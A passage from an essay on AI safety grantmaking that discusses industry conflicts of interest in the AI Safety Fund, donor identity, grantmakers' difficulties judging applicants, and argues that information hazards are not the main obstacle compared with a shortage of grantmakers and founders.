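Conflicts of interest can make a funder's judgement harder to trust. The AI Safety Fund's founding backers include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. In 2024, when the independent Meridian Institute ran it, the fund promised that criticism of its backers wouldn't disqualify a proposal. Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has managed the money directly since Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, according to the forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The promise may still hold, but applicants now have to rely on the industry's word. The fund chose one group of grantees from over 100 proposals, so it could easily favour research that suits its backers without anyone noticing.

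Funding tied to AI companies may grow a lot. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give $37 billion to $100 billion a year to all causes once the companies are publicly traded. Donors who got rich from an AI company may be reluctant to support research that would slow it down. They may also prefer safety work that improves its products, which is the work most likely to have spillover. Drug companies create similar conflicts of interest in biology, as Tonix did with horsepox.

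Even without a conflict, the donor's identity can affect a grant's value. Coefficient Giving says a conservative policy group benefits from having recognisably conservative donors, and a European one from having European donors. A funder may therefore be the wrong source of money for a project it thinks is excellent.

### What grantmakers say is difficult

The grantmakers whom 80,000 Hours interviewed talked mostly about having too little information to judge people. Applicants exaggerate, experts disagree, and donors sometimes overrule their own advisers. Grantmakers also worry that a project may have reached them only because other funders had good reasons to refuse it. This worry resembles the unilateralist's curse, but it applies to bad projects of every kind.

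Some funders regret grants that they now think did harm. The guide's examples are advocacy that caused a political backlash and poor research that discredited a promising approach. Neither harm seems to have come from spreading true information.

Neither the guide nor Muehlhauser's post mentions information hazards. The omission is only weak evidence that hazards are unimportant, because both were written to recruit grantmakers, and anyone handling a hazardous proposal has a reason to keep quiet about it. The guide was also written by a former employee of Coefficient Giving, the main funder of 80,000 Hours. Grantmakers do consider hazards when someone raises them. In 2023 a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund told a worried donor that advancing AI's capabilities more than its safety was the most obvious way the fund's projects could do harm.

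The projects that funders can't get started are better evidence. The ones Muehlhauser wants somebody to create include a credible scorecard for AI companies and more outside auditors. A scorecard has almost no information hazard, and auditors can keep sensitive findings private. If hazards were the main difficulty, projects like these would be easy to fund. They need founders, and grantmakers with time to find those founders. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team was hiring at the same time, so AI isn't the only field that needs staff.

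The sixth premise is therefore false as stated. Information hazards make some technical grants harder to judge, especially when a general method might also make AI more capable. The shortage of grantmakers and the lack of an agreed measure affect nearly all grants, including these.
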